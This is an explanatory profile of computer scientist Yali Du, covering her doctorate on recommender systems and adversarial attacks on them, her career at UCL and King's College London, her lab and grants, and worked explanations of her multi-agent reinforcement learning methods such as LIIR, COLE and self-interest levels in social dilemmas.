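# Yali Du: career and research in multi-agent reinforcement learning

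## How did Yali Du come to study multi-agent learning?

Yali Du is a computer scientist who studies how learning systems can cooperate with one another and with people. King's College London's *Yali Du* page lists her as Senior Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence and head of the Distributed AI Research Group, and she also leads the university's Cooperative AI Lab. Her doctorate, however, was on recommender systems, which suggest films and products to customers.

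Du's current field builds on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system, called an agent, observes its situation and acts, then receives a number called a reward from its environment. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives earlier rewards more weight.

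In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, and each one's result depends on what the others do. For example, a robot might carry boxes across a warehouse and earn a point for each delivery. The shortest route runs through a narrow doorway, and the way round takes twice as long. If the robot is alone, it soon learns to use the doorway. If a second robot is learning in the same way and coming from the other side, the doorway is still the best choice for either robot when the other goes round, but if both head for it, they jam and neither earns anything. What a robot has learned can also become wrong. If it learned to go round because the other always took the doorway, it has learned the wrong thing as soon as the other changes its habit.

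### The doctorate in Sydney

Du earned her doctorate at the University of Technology Sydney. Her thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Factorization-Based Algorithms for Recommendation Systems* (Du, 2019), is dated July 2019 and has no chapter on multi-agent learning. In it, she names Dacheng Tao as her adviser and credits Jinfeng Yi with introducing her to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail.

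A recommender system has to predict how customers would rate items they have not tried, and it usually has few ratings to work from. In the Amazon review data that Du used, up to 99.9% of the possible ratings are missing. Matrix factorisation is a common way to fill such gaps, and a made-up table of three viewers and three films can illustrate it.

| | Comedy | Thriller | Comic thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
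| Ana | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | ? |

Suppose two numbers are enough to describe each viewer and each film. Ana gets (4, 2), Ben (1, 4) and Chloe (3, 2). The comedy gets (1, 0), the thriller (0, 1) and the comic thriller (1, ½). The program predicts a rating by multiplying the viewer's numbers by the film's and adding the results. For Ana and the comic thriller this gives 4 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 5, which matches her actual rating. For Chloe it gives 3 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 4, so the film is worth suggesting to her. Nobody tells the program which film is the comedy. It searches for numbers that reproduce the known ratings. In matrix terms, it approximates the ratings table R by a product UVᵀ, where U has a short row for each user and V has a short row for each item. The prediction depends on the rows being short. If each had three numbers, any value would fit Chloe's missing rating,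 but with two, only a 4 is consistent with the other eight ratings.

When nearly the whole table is blank, even short rows are hard to estimate, and the first half of the thesis is about what other data a system can use. One source is the review a customer writes alongside a star rating. Earlier methods had used that text to describe either the item or the user, though a review is one user's opinion of one item. Du, working with Chang Xu and Tao, treated it as "privileged information", which is data available to a learner during training but not afterwards. Her model learns to use the words of the review to account for the gap between the predicted and actual ratings, so a complaint about the price can explain a low score that would otherwise distort the estimate of that customer's tastes. Across five categories of Amazon products, the mean squared error averaged 1.136, compared with 1.151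 for the best rival that used reviews and 1.297 for a factorisation without them, so most of the gain came from using reviews at all. On watches, the lead over that rival (1.451 to 1.466) was smaller than the variation between runs.

Some users divide a fixed amount among items, such as votes among candidates or savings among funds. Written as fractions, such a user's row consists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. All the possible rows together form a simplex (for three items, a triangle). Du argued that straight-line distance misrepresents how far apart two such rows are. She measured distance either by mapping the simplex onto a sphere or by transforming the fractions and then using straight-line distance.

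A recommendation system may also have information about people and products beforehand, such as a person's age and gender or a film's genre and release date, but much of it may be wrong or irrelevant. Du's method, Robust Inductive Matrix Completion, predicts ratings from these features and suppresses whole features that it identifies as noise. She proved that the method can recover the true matrices behind the ratings if the features are perfect, and that it needs fewer ratings if the features are informative but imperfect.

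The second half of the thesis is about attack and defence. Fraudsters can feed false data into an open system, and Du asked how few features of a case they would have to change to reverse the system's prediction. An attacker can alter every pixel of an image slightly, but a feature such as the day of the week can only be switched from one value to another. Du therefore worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts each feature, because those can vary smoothly. Her procedure alters the embeddings until the prediction flips, drops the feature whose embedding has changed least from the attack, and repeats this until only one or two altered features remain. It then replaces each of these with the real value whose embedding is nearest. The attack succeeds if the prediction is still reversed. The method assumes that the attacker knows the model's internal workings.

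Du ran the test on 200 randomly chosen cases. In data on phone app use, with eight context features such as weather and city, changing two features reversed 95.5% of the predictions of Wide&Deep, a Google model, and 99% of those of a model called Neural Factorization Machine. Random changes reversed 25% and 15%. In data on film tags, a single change reversed Wide&Deep's prediction every time. This 100% result, which the thesis emphasizes, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model predicts whether a user has attached a certain tag to a film, and the attack changes only the tag. Changing the tag changes the question, so some of the reversed predictions may have been correct. This is less of a problem for the phone app result.

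For the defence, Du trained an ordinary recommender and then a second network with random noise in its inner layers, so that it had to give steady answers under small disturbances. Because noise alone could reduce accuracy, the second network also learned to reproduce the first one's outputs, a technique known as distillation, and the activity of one or two of its inner layers. On a set of 100,000 film ratings, a strong standard attack succeeded in 77.8% of cases against the plain recommender and in 57.5% against the best version of the defence. The share of users whose held-back film appeared among the top ten suggestions barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.713. Distillation without the noise only lowered the attack's success rate to 76.5%. At the highest noise level, copying one inner layer worked better than copying two, although the chapter's main idea was to copy several in stages.

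### The papers of 2019

The last paper in the thesis's list of publications, *Grid-Wise Control for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Game AI* (2019), is not part of any chapter. In it, Han, Sun and colleagues taught a program to command armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. Du shares equal credit with Lei Han and Peng Sun, both of Tencent AI Lab in Shenzhen. Her affiliations on the paper are the University of Technology Sydney and UBTECH SAIC, a centre at the University of Sydney. Their other co-authors worked at Tencent, Northwestern University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

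An army is hard to control because units die and new ones arrive, while most methods of the time assumed a fixed number of agents. If a single controller chooses for every unit, the number of possible joint moves also grows exponentially with the number of units. Five units with nine possible actions each have 9⁵, or 59,049, joint moves. Separate learners avoid this growth, but, as with the two robots at the doorway, each one's surroundings keep changing as the others learn.

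Han and colleagues avoided both difficulties by assigning actions to places on the map. Their network, GridNet, takes the battlefield as a grid and outputs an action for every square. Each unit carries out the action for the square it stands on, and actions for empty squares have no effect. Units can therefore come and go without any change to the network. Because the network applies the same filters across the whole map, a tactic that one unit discovers is immediately available to the others. The team tested GridNet on battles between equal groups of five units and between mixed armies of random size, and reported very strong policies in many of them. The method needs a view of the entire map, so its coordination is centralized. In the same year, Du, Han and colleagues (2019) turned in *LIIR* to agents that each have their own policy and receive only a team reward. They had each agent learn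 an additional reward of its own.

Her other reinforcement-learning paper of 2019 had a single agent in it. Robots often learn from sparse rewards: a robotic hand that must turn a block to a given position earns nothing until it succeeds, and at first it never does. An existing technique, hindsight experience replay, makes use of the failures by pretending that wherever the block ended up was the goal all along. Fang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Curriculum-guided Hindsight Experience Replay*, asked which failures deserve a replay. They scored a set A of failed attempts by

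F(A) = λ·F_prox(A) + F_div(A),

where F_prox measures how close the attempts came to the real goal and F_div how varied they are. The weight λ starts small and grows by a constant factor after every episode, so the agent begins with variety and moves on to near misses. The order matters because an untrained agent has hardly any near misses to replay. In robotics tests, among them tasks for a robotic hand, the agents learned faster and ended up performing better than with earlier methods. Meng Fang, Han and Zhengyou Zhang were at Tencent Robotics X, Tianyi Zhou was at the University of Washington, and Du was by now at University College London.

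Du does not explain in her thesis why she turned to reinforcement learning. Some of her collaborators were the same before and after the change. Fang had worked with her on defending recommender systems, and Tao is a co-author of the *LIIR* paper, but this overlap does not show who introduced whom to the subject.

### University College London

Du had moved to London by December 2019, when the hindsight paper came out at the NeurIPS conference with her new address on it. She was a postdoctoral research fellow at University College London, according to The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics. In her own list of *Talks & Articles*, she includes a course on multi-agent artificial intelligence that she taught there in 2019/20, the academic year after her thesis on recommenders. Its topics included game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning.

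Her research in these years ranged more widely than the course. In a text-based game, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that keeps its knowledge of the game as a graph of facts ("kitchen has food") and divides the graph into parts, such as the rooms it has visited and the objects it is carrying. When it chooses a command, it gives more weight to the parts that matter at that moment. Four of the six authors were at the University of Technology Sydney or Tencent, and Du was the only one in London. In a game called Detective, the agent averaged 308 points out of 360, compared with 207.9 for the best earlier agent in the comparison. It scored only 0.2 out of 25 in Dragon and 1.6 out of 30 in Acorncourt, where an older agent that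 picks its commands from a list of valid ones scored 10.

She continued her multi-agent work alongside this. A bibliography page titled *Yali Du* lists a 2020 paper on communication between traffic signals and a 2021 paper on which agents should communicate with which. She also kept working on recommendation, applying reinforcement learning to it in another 2021 paper.

On 8 May 2021, Cooperative AI Lab's *News* listed two papers accepted at the International Conference on Machine Learning, both on game theory. One concerns alpha-rank, a method that ranks agents by modelling a population in which successful strategies spread. It can handle cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a simple league table cannot represent. But it needs a result for every pairing, and a hundred agents make 4,950 pairings. Du and her co-authors used low-rank matrix completion to estimate the ranking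 from a few of those results. This is the same problem as Chloe's missing rating, with agents in place of viewers and films, and it is the clearest link between Du's doctorate and her later work.

The other paper is about learning in nonzero-sum stochastic games with potentials. The warehouse is an example of a stochastic game, in which everyone's actions change the situation and each player collects its own rewards. The game is nonzero-sum if one player's gain need not be another's loss. It has a potential if a single function increases whenever any one player improves its own rewards by changing only its own policy. The doorway is a small example, since a robot increases this function by backing out of a jam or by taking the doorway when it is free. In such games, players who each pursue their own interest all increase the same function, which makes it much easier to predict where their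 learning will end.

Du moved from University College London to King's College London as a Lecturer in Artificial Intelligence. *Talks & Articles* lists her as teaching optimisation methods at King's in 2021/22, so she moved no later than that academic year.

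## What posts does she hold, and who works with her?

Du joined King's as a Lecturer. In Britain, a Lecturer is usually a full member of a department who does research as well as teaching. The ranks above are Senior Lecturer, Reader (at some universities) and Professor. A Lecturer is roughly equivalent to an American assistant professor, and a Senior Lecturer to an associate professor, so Du can appear under two titles for the same job.

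Du was still a Lecturer in spring 2024. MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, called her a "Lecturer (Assistant Professor)" in *Learning to Cooperate in Multi-Agent Systems*, its notice for a talk she gave there that March. King's College London (2024) gave the same rank on 2 April, in an item about a panel she had joined to advise The Washington Post on what counts as AI. She was promoted within the next twelve months, since she was a Senior Lecturer by 28 March 2025, when she spoke in the seminar series of UCL ELLIS, a machine-learning unit at University College London. Her own website gave her title in spring 2025 as "Senior Lecturer (Associate Professor)". The lab's website uses only "Associate Professor", and King's uses only "Senior Lecturer".

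King's has also listed her as head of the Distributed AI Research Group since at least March 2026, though her profile there gives no starting date. This group is a section of the Department of Informatics, whereas the Cooperative AI Lab is her own team. *Reasoning and interaction for social artificial intelligence* (Black, Brandão and colleagues, 2022), which Du wrote with fourteen others from the department, described research on multi-agent systems at King's as falling mainly into two groups. Reasoning and Planning works with logic and formal models of argument. Distributed AI uses political and economic theory to study how people and programs affect one another, including through social norms, trust and reputation, financial markets and voting. Reinforcement learning was one strand among many, so the group she now heads has much wider interests than her own.

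On 1 March 2024 she also became a Turing Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. She was one of 51 new fellows, according to STAI CDT's *Dr Elizabeth Black and Dr Yali Du are appointed Turing Fellows* (2024). STAI CDT is a doctoral training centre for safe and trusted AI at King's, which Black directs and where Du is a supervisor. Turing Fellows keep their university jobs. The call for applications, which the University of Edinburgh republished in Bayes Centre's *Partner News* (2023), offered two years without funding. In return for contributing to the institute's work, fellows can use its London building, attend its events, claim a travel allowance and run an interest group, according to University of Leeds' *Turing Fellows and Researchers*. The Turing AI Fellowship is a separate award that comes with five years of public research money.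 Yulan He, a professor in Du's department, holds one.

Du's two-year fellowship ran out at the end of February 2026, and it is unclear whether she is still a fellow. The lab's news continues to November 2026 and has no entry about a renewal. King's College London's *The Turing University Network* does not mention her either, but it lists only the university's two contacts for the institute.

### The lab

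The Cooperative AI Lab's *Team Members* page, as of June 2026, lists Du, one visiting professor, two postdoctoral researchers, fourteen doctoral students and a visiting student from Jilin University in China. Du is the only supervisor listed for six of the doctoral students. Five others have a second supervisor, Yulan He in two cases. The remaining three are at other universities, one at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands and two at the University of Southampton, and Du supervises them jointly with academics there.

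The list was already missing a third postdoc, Zhongjiang Yao, who had joined in April, and two more doctoral students arrived in October. That makes about three postdocs and sixteen doctoral students in late 2026. The number may be lower, because the lab rarely announces departures and the three students at other universities, who all began in 2021, may have finished. Even so, this is a large group for someone who was a Lecturer until 2024 or 2025. The lab says it normally takes two or three doctoral students a year, and joint supervision accounts for much of the rest.

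Between March and October 2026, the Cooperative AI Lab also welcomed six visitors: five doctoral students, from Tsinghua, Zhejiang, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Hong Kong Polytechnic and Manchester universities, and a researcher from the technology company Fujitsu.

In January 2026, the lab congratulated postdocs Richard Willis and Hao Liang and doctoral students Zihao Guo and Shuqing Shi on three papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Liang had joined in December 2024 to work on multi-agent learning and causality. The papers concerned social dilemmas, coalitions and exploration. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but they all do worse if everyone does this. Exploration is how an agent tries out actions whose results it does not yet know.

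The lab called these three projects "RL-pure (100%)" (RL is reinforcement learning), which by then set them apart from much of its work. Of the nine papers it had announced the previous October, at least six were about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some dealt with how these models reason in steps before answering. One studied agents built on language models for the "spiral of silence", in which people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking up. Du had moved from recommendation to reinforcement learning around 2019, and much of her group has since moved to language models.

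### Collaborators and grants

The visiting professor, Joel Z. Leibo, is a researcher at Google DeepMind and the outside collaborator who appears most often in the lab's news. He and Du gave a tutorial called "Cooperative multi-agent learning: a review of progress and challenges" at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in December 2022. They repeated it two months later at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main meetings. In December 2023 the lab completed a written review of the same subject with DeepMind. The lab also developed SocialJax with Leibo. This set of software social dilemmas for testing agents came out in March 2025.

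Some of Du's partnerships began before she came to London. Lei Han co-wrote all three of her 2019 papers on reinforcement learning, and Meng Fang and Dacheng Tao had already worked with her on recommender systems. Her most visible partnership within her department at King's is with He, through the two students they share.

Other people joined her through her grants. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds much of Britain's university research in these fields, has supported two of her projects. The lab announced the first, "Exploring Causality in Reinforcement Learning for Robust Decision Making", on 1 January 2024. The grant paid for a postdoc. The lab did not publish the amount.

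Suppose a robot in the warehouse has learned that the doorway is usually free when the lights are low. This is only because fewer robots work at night, when the managers turn the lights down. If the managers begin to dim the lights by day to save electricity, the robot will head straight into the traffic. A robot that had learned to go by the number of other robots would be unaffected. An agent that has learned a cause can cope with changes that mislead one relying on a coincidence, and "robust" in the title refers to this reliability.

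Causality also matters in teamwork. When a whole team receives one reward, a learning method has to work out how much each agent contributed, a problem known as credit assignment. An agent that was near a box when it was delivered may not have helped deliver it. King's College London's page *Dr Yali Du* lists a paper on "causal credit assignment" for teams that learn from recorded data. Her interest in causality predates the grant. In April 2021, IJCAI, an international AI conference, accepted a paper of hers that took the reverse approach, using reinforcement learning to discover causal relations.

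The second grant is for models of human behaviour. Gustav Markkula of the University of Leeds leads the project, with Du and Matteo Leonetti, both of King's, as co-investigators. The University of Leeds' *Discipline hop for high-fidelity, high-generalisation models of human behaviour* lists its value as £182,000 and its dates as 1 March 2025 to 30 September 2026. The "hop" is Markkula's move from road safety and vehicle automation to the computing team at King's that hosts the project.

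Engineers who want to predict how pedestrians will behave around a new kind of vehicle can use two kinds of model. The first is trained on large amounts of recorded behaviour, but nobody has recordings of people meeting a vehicle that is not yet on the road. The second is based on a theory of how people perceive and decide, and such models work well in the particular situations they were designed for but poorly in the variety of a real street.

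The project tries to combine the two by treating people as "boundedly optimal", meaning that a pedestrian does the best that human eyes, legs and attention allow. The program rewards a simulated pedestrian for crossing quickly and unhurt, makes its view of the traffic as imprecise as a person's, and uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that earns the most reward under those limits. If the theory is right, the simulated pedestrian will also make human mistakes, such as misjudging the speed of an approaching car. Because its behaviour comes from goals and limits instead of past examples, it should react plausibly to a vehicle that no one has encountered before.

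Much depends on whether the researchers choose the right reward and limits. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some combination of the two, so a good fit to existing data would prove little. A new situation would be a better test. The researchers planned only a proof of concept on encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, using data from Leeds City Council.

Another grant, from the government's AI Security Institute, supports research on groups of LLM agents, which are large language models set up to take actions or make decisions.

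### Awards, editing and conferences

In February 2023, Du spoke in the New Faculty Highlights programme at the same AAAI conference as the second tutorial with Leibo. According to Imperial College London's *DoC's research highlighted in AAAI 2023 New Faculty Highlights Program*, the programme invites new faculty members, and people new to similar jobs in industry, to survey their research in a half-hour talk. Du lists her selection as an award, so it is one that recognises a promising start rather than a particular result. Later that month she attended a "Rising Star in AI" symposium at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia.

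Her duties at conferences grew over the same years. Computer scientists publish new work mainly at conferences, where other researchers decide which papers to accept. Du began in December 2019, when two conferences invited her to join their programme committees, which review submissions. By August 2021 AAAI had invited her to take a senior place on its committee. In 2024 she was an area chair at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. An area chair oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. She was also on the NeurIPS organising committee that year, as a communications chair, and in 2023 she had helped organise AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. She is also an editor of two journals, the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* and *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*.

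Outside academia, she has contributed to a briefing on AI for the British Parliament and spoken to companies that might use her methods. In September 2024 she gave a talk on cooperative agents and robotics at Ocado Technology, part of an online grocery business that runs robotic warehouses. Her other hosts that autumn included the drug maker AstraZeneca and J.P. Morgan's AI research group.

On 8 November 2026 Du gave an invited keynote at a workshop on LLM agents for social simulation at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management in Rome. Simulated societies are useful where experiments on real people would be impractical, and they have usually run on rules that researchers write in advance. According to CIKM 2026's *Accepted workshops*, language models could let the simulated people interpret their situation and adapt to it. Researchers then have to check whether the agents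 behave as people would, which is much the same problem as with the simulated pedestrians in the Leeds project. The conference also had at least three workshops on recommender systems, the subject of Du's doctorate.

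## How does her research get learning agents to cooperate?

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning in a Complex World* (Du, 2023) summarises her talk at AAAI that February. She argued that machine learning was moving from fixed datasets towards feedback from the world. Once a model's decisions affect other agents, choosing well becomes a multi-agent problem. She grouped her papers under four headings: scalability and cooperation, evaluating agents, learning with a human in the loop, and applications.

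Much of the work under the first heading is about teams whose members share one reward, which raises the problem of credit assignment. After that talk, Du published most of her work on two harder situations. One is zero-shot coordination, in which an agent has to work with a human or machine partner it did not train with. The other is social dilemmas.

### Who earned the reward?

Suppose two agents play a game in which each holds a whole number and can raise it by 1, lower it by 1 or leave it alone. The closer the two numbers are to a target, the larger the reward the agents share. If the target is 5 and the agents start at 2 and 8, their distances from it add up to 6. If the first agent then moves to 3 and the second to 9, the distances are 2 and 4, which still add up to 6. The first agent made a good move and the second a bad one, but the reward is unchanged, so neither can learn anything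 from it.

Du and colleagues designed the game as a quick check on LIIR ("learning individual intrinsic reward"), their 2019 method that gives each agent a private reward on top of the team's. Nobody writes these private rewards by hand. A neural network produces them, and training adjusts the network along with the agents' policies. Agent i learns from the sum

r_team + λ·rᵢ,

where rᵢ is its private reward and λ is a fixed weight, 0.01 in the 2019 experiments. Let θᵢ stand for the numbers that determine agent i's policy, and η for the numbers that determine the private rewards. Training alternates between two updates. The first improves each policy:

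θᵢ′ = θᵢ + α · ∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ

Jᵢ is the total that agent i can expect from the summed reward, and α is a small step size. The agent shifts its policy in whichever direction raises that total. The second update improves the private rewards:

η′ = η + β · ∂J_team(θ′)/∂η

J_team counts only the team's reward, and β is another small step size. The private rewards do not appear in J_team, so they can affect it only through the policies they have just helped to shape. The program therefore uses the chain rule to calculate how a slightly different private reward would have changed each new policy θᵢ′, and how that change would have affected the team's reward. In the number game, a larger private reward for moving towards the target makes that move more likely, which increases the team's reward, so the program raises the private reward again. The private rewards LIIR learned for the game did distinguish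 moves towards the target from moves away.

The network and its private rewards are needed only during training, when the program has access to all the information. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations, unlike in GridNet.

The second update accounts for only the next policy update, so it misses a private reward that would help later. Accounting for more policy updates is possible but can make the estimate unreliable. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared two ways of estimating the second update in the single-agent method that LIIR extends. They did about equally well with one policy update, but after five, one of them had little correlation with the true value.

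Du and colleagues tested LIIR on four battles in StarCraft II, two between groups of marines and two between mixed armies. LIIR did better than agents that learned independently, agents with a shared critic (a network that estimates how well things are going), and QMIX, a leading method that estimates a value for each agent's action and combines these into a value for the team. The private reward for attacking was generally low for badly wounded units, which makes tactical sense. To support this, the researchers reported a cosine similarity between reward and health of 0.67 in one battle and 0.55 in another. This is weaker evidence than a correlation, because cosine similarity can be high even when the reward does not vary with health.

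The NeurIPS reviewers accepted the results but were less impressed by the idea. One called LIIR "a straightforward extension of learning intrinsic reward" to cooperative teams and its technical contributions "somewhat limited". LIIR builds on *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), in which a single agent learns an extra reward by the same pair of updates. That earlier method improved learning in all 15 Atari games tested. A second reviewer also considered LIIR a straightforward application of a known method, but credited the paper with good empirical contributions. The third found LIIR convoluted, but thought private rewards worth exploring for agents that cannot communicate.

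One objection was that many of the learned reward curves overlapped, even though the paper's main motivation was to get different agents to behave differently. Du and colleagues replied that agents with similar observations would naturally get similar rewards. They acknowledged that their method drew on the 2018 method but argued that their way of tying several private rewards to one team reward was new. The conference accepted the paper because the approach was well motivated and worked in practice. The reviewers had a point about novelty, since with only one agent the two formulas above are essentially those of 2018.

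LIIR's lead in StarCraft did not last. Researchers later got very high win rates from QMIX on the benchmark's hard battles after modest tuning, so some of LIIR's 2019 margin may have come from the rival methods' settings. In *AIIR-MIX*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the private rewards but objected to simply adding them to the team's reward. They used a network to combine the two differently depending on the situation, and reported higher win rates than both LIIR and QMIX.

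LIIR also struggles when the team's reward is almost always zero, because changing the private rewards then makes no visible difference to the team's reward, and the second update has no signal to learn from. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Incorporating Generalized Human Expertise*, addressed this with simple rules extracted from recorded play. One rule, close to what LIIR seems to have learned unaided, has a unit move rather than attack when its health falls below 15. An agent's private reward is higher the closer its preferences are to the rules. Wu and colleagues reported better results than LIIR, which was still a standard comparison six years after its publication.

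### Working with strangers

An agent that practises only with copies of itself, a method called self-play, tends to learn conventions that other agents may not share. For example, two warehouse robots that always train together may learn that the one coming from the east goes through a doorway first, so they never jam. But a robot from another warehouse may have learned that the one from the west goes first. If it meets one of them at the doorway, either both go or both wait.

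The usual remedy is to train with a varied population of partners and maximise the average result. *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Du wrote with researchers in Manchester and Shanghai, showed how the average can be misleading. Suppose a population has three strategies, A, B and C, and training adds a fourth. These made-up scores show how well each pair does together.

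| | A | B | C | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 10 | – | 4 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 4 | – | 3 |

Although the average over all pairs has risen from 5.3 to 6.2, which suggests that training is working, A still does best with B, B with A, and C with B, rather than with the newcomer. The other agents also still do badly with C. Li and colleagues called this "cooperative incompatibility". They found it in the training of an existing method, MEP, where the average reward kept rising while many strategies still did better with old partners than with new ones.

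They detect the problem by drawing an arrow from each strategy to the partner with which it scores highest. A new strategy that receives no arrows gets a score of 1, and one that receives as many as possible gets 0. Their framework, COLE, is designed to lower this score for each new strategy. It first has every pair play together to fill in the table of results. Then it rates the strategies and makes those that cooperate badly more likely to be chosen as training partners. In the example, that partner would usually be C.

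The rating uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when the members join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. Ten members can join in 3,628,800 orders, so the program averages over a random sample of them. It also gives a bonus to partners it has seldom chosen, to avoid practising with the same few.

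Finally, COLE trains a new strategy s to maximise

J = E[w(s, p)] + α·w(s, s)

and adds it to the population. Here w(s, p) is the score of s with partner p, and E is the average over the chosen partners. The last term is the score of s with a copy of itself, so self-play remains part of the training. Li and colleagues proved that repeating these steps leads to a strategy that the others prefer to any alternative nearby. The proof assumes that each round of training succeeds in producing a strategy that ranks high enough, which is the difficult part in practice.

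They tested COLE in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one test, the partners were expert programs trained by COLE and four rival methods. The table gives the average scores of two versions of COLE, each beside the highest-scoring rival in the same group of experts. One version used self-play for a quarter of its practice, and the other didn't use it at all.

| Kitchen | COLE, a quarter self-play | Best rival | COLE, no self-play | Best rival |
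|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 212.8 | 209.8 | 169.8 | 199.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 178.8 | 179.8 | 182.8 | 179.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 166.3 | 158.8 | 118.1 | 142.7 |
| Forced Coordination | 86.4 | 70.3 | 46.4 | 79.3 |
| Counter Circuit | 105.8 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 60.3 |

With some self-play, COLE came first in four kitchens out of five, by about 1% in Cramped Room and up to 38% in Counter Circuit. Without it, COLE lost to at least one rival in three kitchens, apparently because practising only with difficult partners prepares an agent poorly for good ones.

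In the other test, the partner was a program that imitates recorded human players. Li and colleagues regarded it as a middling partner because they had limited human data. COLE did best with it in all five kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, the rivals scored only about a third as much from the left-hand position as from the right, while COLE did well from both. The version without self-play did better in two of the kitchens, so the best mixture depends on the partner.

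No people played in these tests, and an imitator is an imperfect substitute because a person can notice what a partner is doing and adapt during the game. A longer paper on COLE, *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), covers coordination with people. The ICML version of the framework handles only two players, and the Shapley calculation still takes a lot of computation, even with sampling.

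### When selfishness pays

The cooks in Overcooked share a score, so each wants the other to do well. In a social dilemma that is no longer true. The standard example has two players who each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs for the player making the choice:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other does, yet if both defect they get 1 each instead of 3.

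Now suppose each player keeps a share s of its own payoff and gives the rest to the other. If both cooperate, they still end up with 3 each, because they give each other equal amounts. If only one defects, the defector gets 5s and the cooperator gets 5(1 − s). Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 is at least 5s, so s can be at most 0.6. Against a defector, it is at least as good when 5(1 − s) is at least 1, so s can be at most 0.8. Both conditions hold only if s is at most 0.6, so this game has a self-interest level of 0.6, meaning the players can keep up to 60% of their rewards and still have reason to cooperate. If they kept 70%, each would want to do the opposite of the other, since defecting against a cooperator would earn 3.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector would earn 1.5 instead of 1.

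*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) introduced two versions of this measure. In the symmetrical version, everyone exchanges the same proportion of their rewards. The general version allows other patterns of transfer and finds the most self-interest the agents can retain. The difference matters in larger groups. For example, suppose people sit in a ring and each can pay 1 to give 3 to the neighbour on the right. If everyone shares equally with the whole group, people in a ring of two can keep 75% of their rewards, but those in a ring of ten can keep only 25%, because most of what a helper's neighbour gives away goes to other people. If it all goes back to the helper instead, everyone can keep 75% however large the ring is. The same contrast appeared in the paper's own games. Some large groups had to share almost everything to cooperate, while others had to share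 no more than small groups did, provided the transfers had the right structure.

A self-interest level indicates how much sharing would be enough, but not how to get players to share. The calculation above also assumes that a player cannot back out after seeing the result.

The selfishness level is a different measure from the self-interest level, despite the similar name. AAMAS accepted a paper on it from Du's lab for 2024, according to the lab's news page at King's College London. Each player keeps its whole payoff and receives a bonus equal to α times everyone's combined payoffs. The selfishness level is the smallest α that makes cooperation stable. In the example, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 + 6α for cooperating and 5 + 5α for defecting, so α must be at least 2. A harder dilemma has a higher selfishness level but a lower self-interest level. For two players, the self-interest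 level is s = (1 + α)/(1 + 2α), which is 0.6 when α is 2.

Most dilemmas involve more than a single choice between two options. In Harvest, a standard test environment, ten agents collect apples, which grow back only if others are left nearby. An agent defects by picking too many apples in a sparse patch, and the damage appears later. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games like this, in which agents can cooperate to different degrees and see only part of the environment. It uses shares that stay fixed throughout the game. If agents instead chose a transfer for every combination of actions, each would need a plan for all of those combinations in every possible situation.

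Such games have no small table of payoffs from which to calculate the threshold, and studying them takes a great many simulated steps. Earlier test environments ran on ordinary processors, which limited how many games could run at once. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite the lab developed with Leibo, contains nine social dilemmas written in JAX, a programming library that can run them on graphics processors. Its developers reported that this made simulation substantially faster. Similar software already existed for single agents, but they knew of no earlier JAX suite for dilemmas that unfold over time. The suite also gives researchers a common set of tests, which the field had lacked.

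In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) criticise several methods for getting agents to cooperate in these games, including one based on the selfishness level, because they require information about everyone's rewards, which an agent in the real world would seldom have. This is a serious objection to using the selfishness level to train agents for such settings. It matters less when researchers use it to measure how difficult a dilemma is, because they can see all the rewards in a simulation.

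Their experiments also address the problem that agents may differ. In one version of Harvest, half the agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other half 1.5. An existing method that penalises unequal rewards made the low earners stop moving. Demir and colleagues got better cooperation by judging each agent against its own range of rewards and letting agents rely on local information.

They did not test reward transfers, but one of their examples shows how these differ from methods that aim at equality. In a prisoner's dilemma, one prisoner has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. A method that compares the two prisoners' sentences treats those years as an unfairness to correct, and may encourage the wrong behaviour. With reward transfers, the extra years cancel out because they are the same whether a prisoner cooperates or defects. Both prisoners can keep up to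 two thirds of their own outcome, as they could without the conviction. The apple example is harder because the agents gain different amounts from each act, and that difference does not cancel out.

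## What has she said and tested about AI safety and human values?

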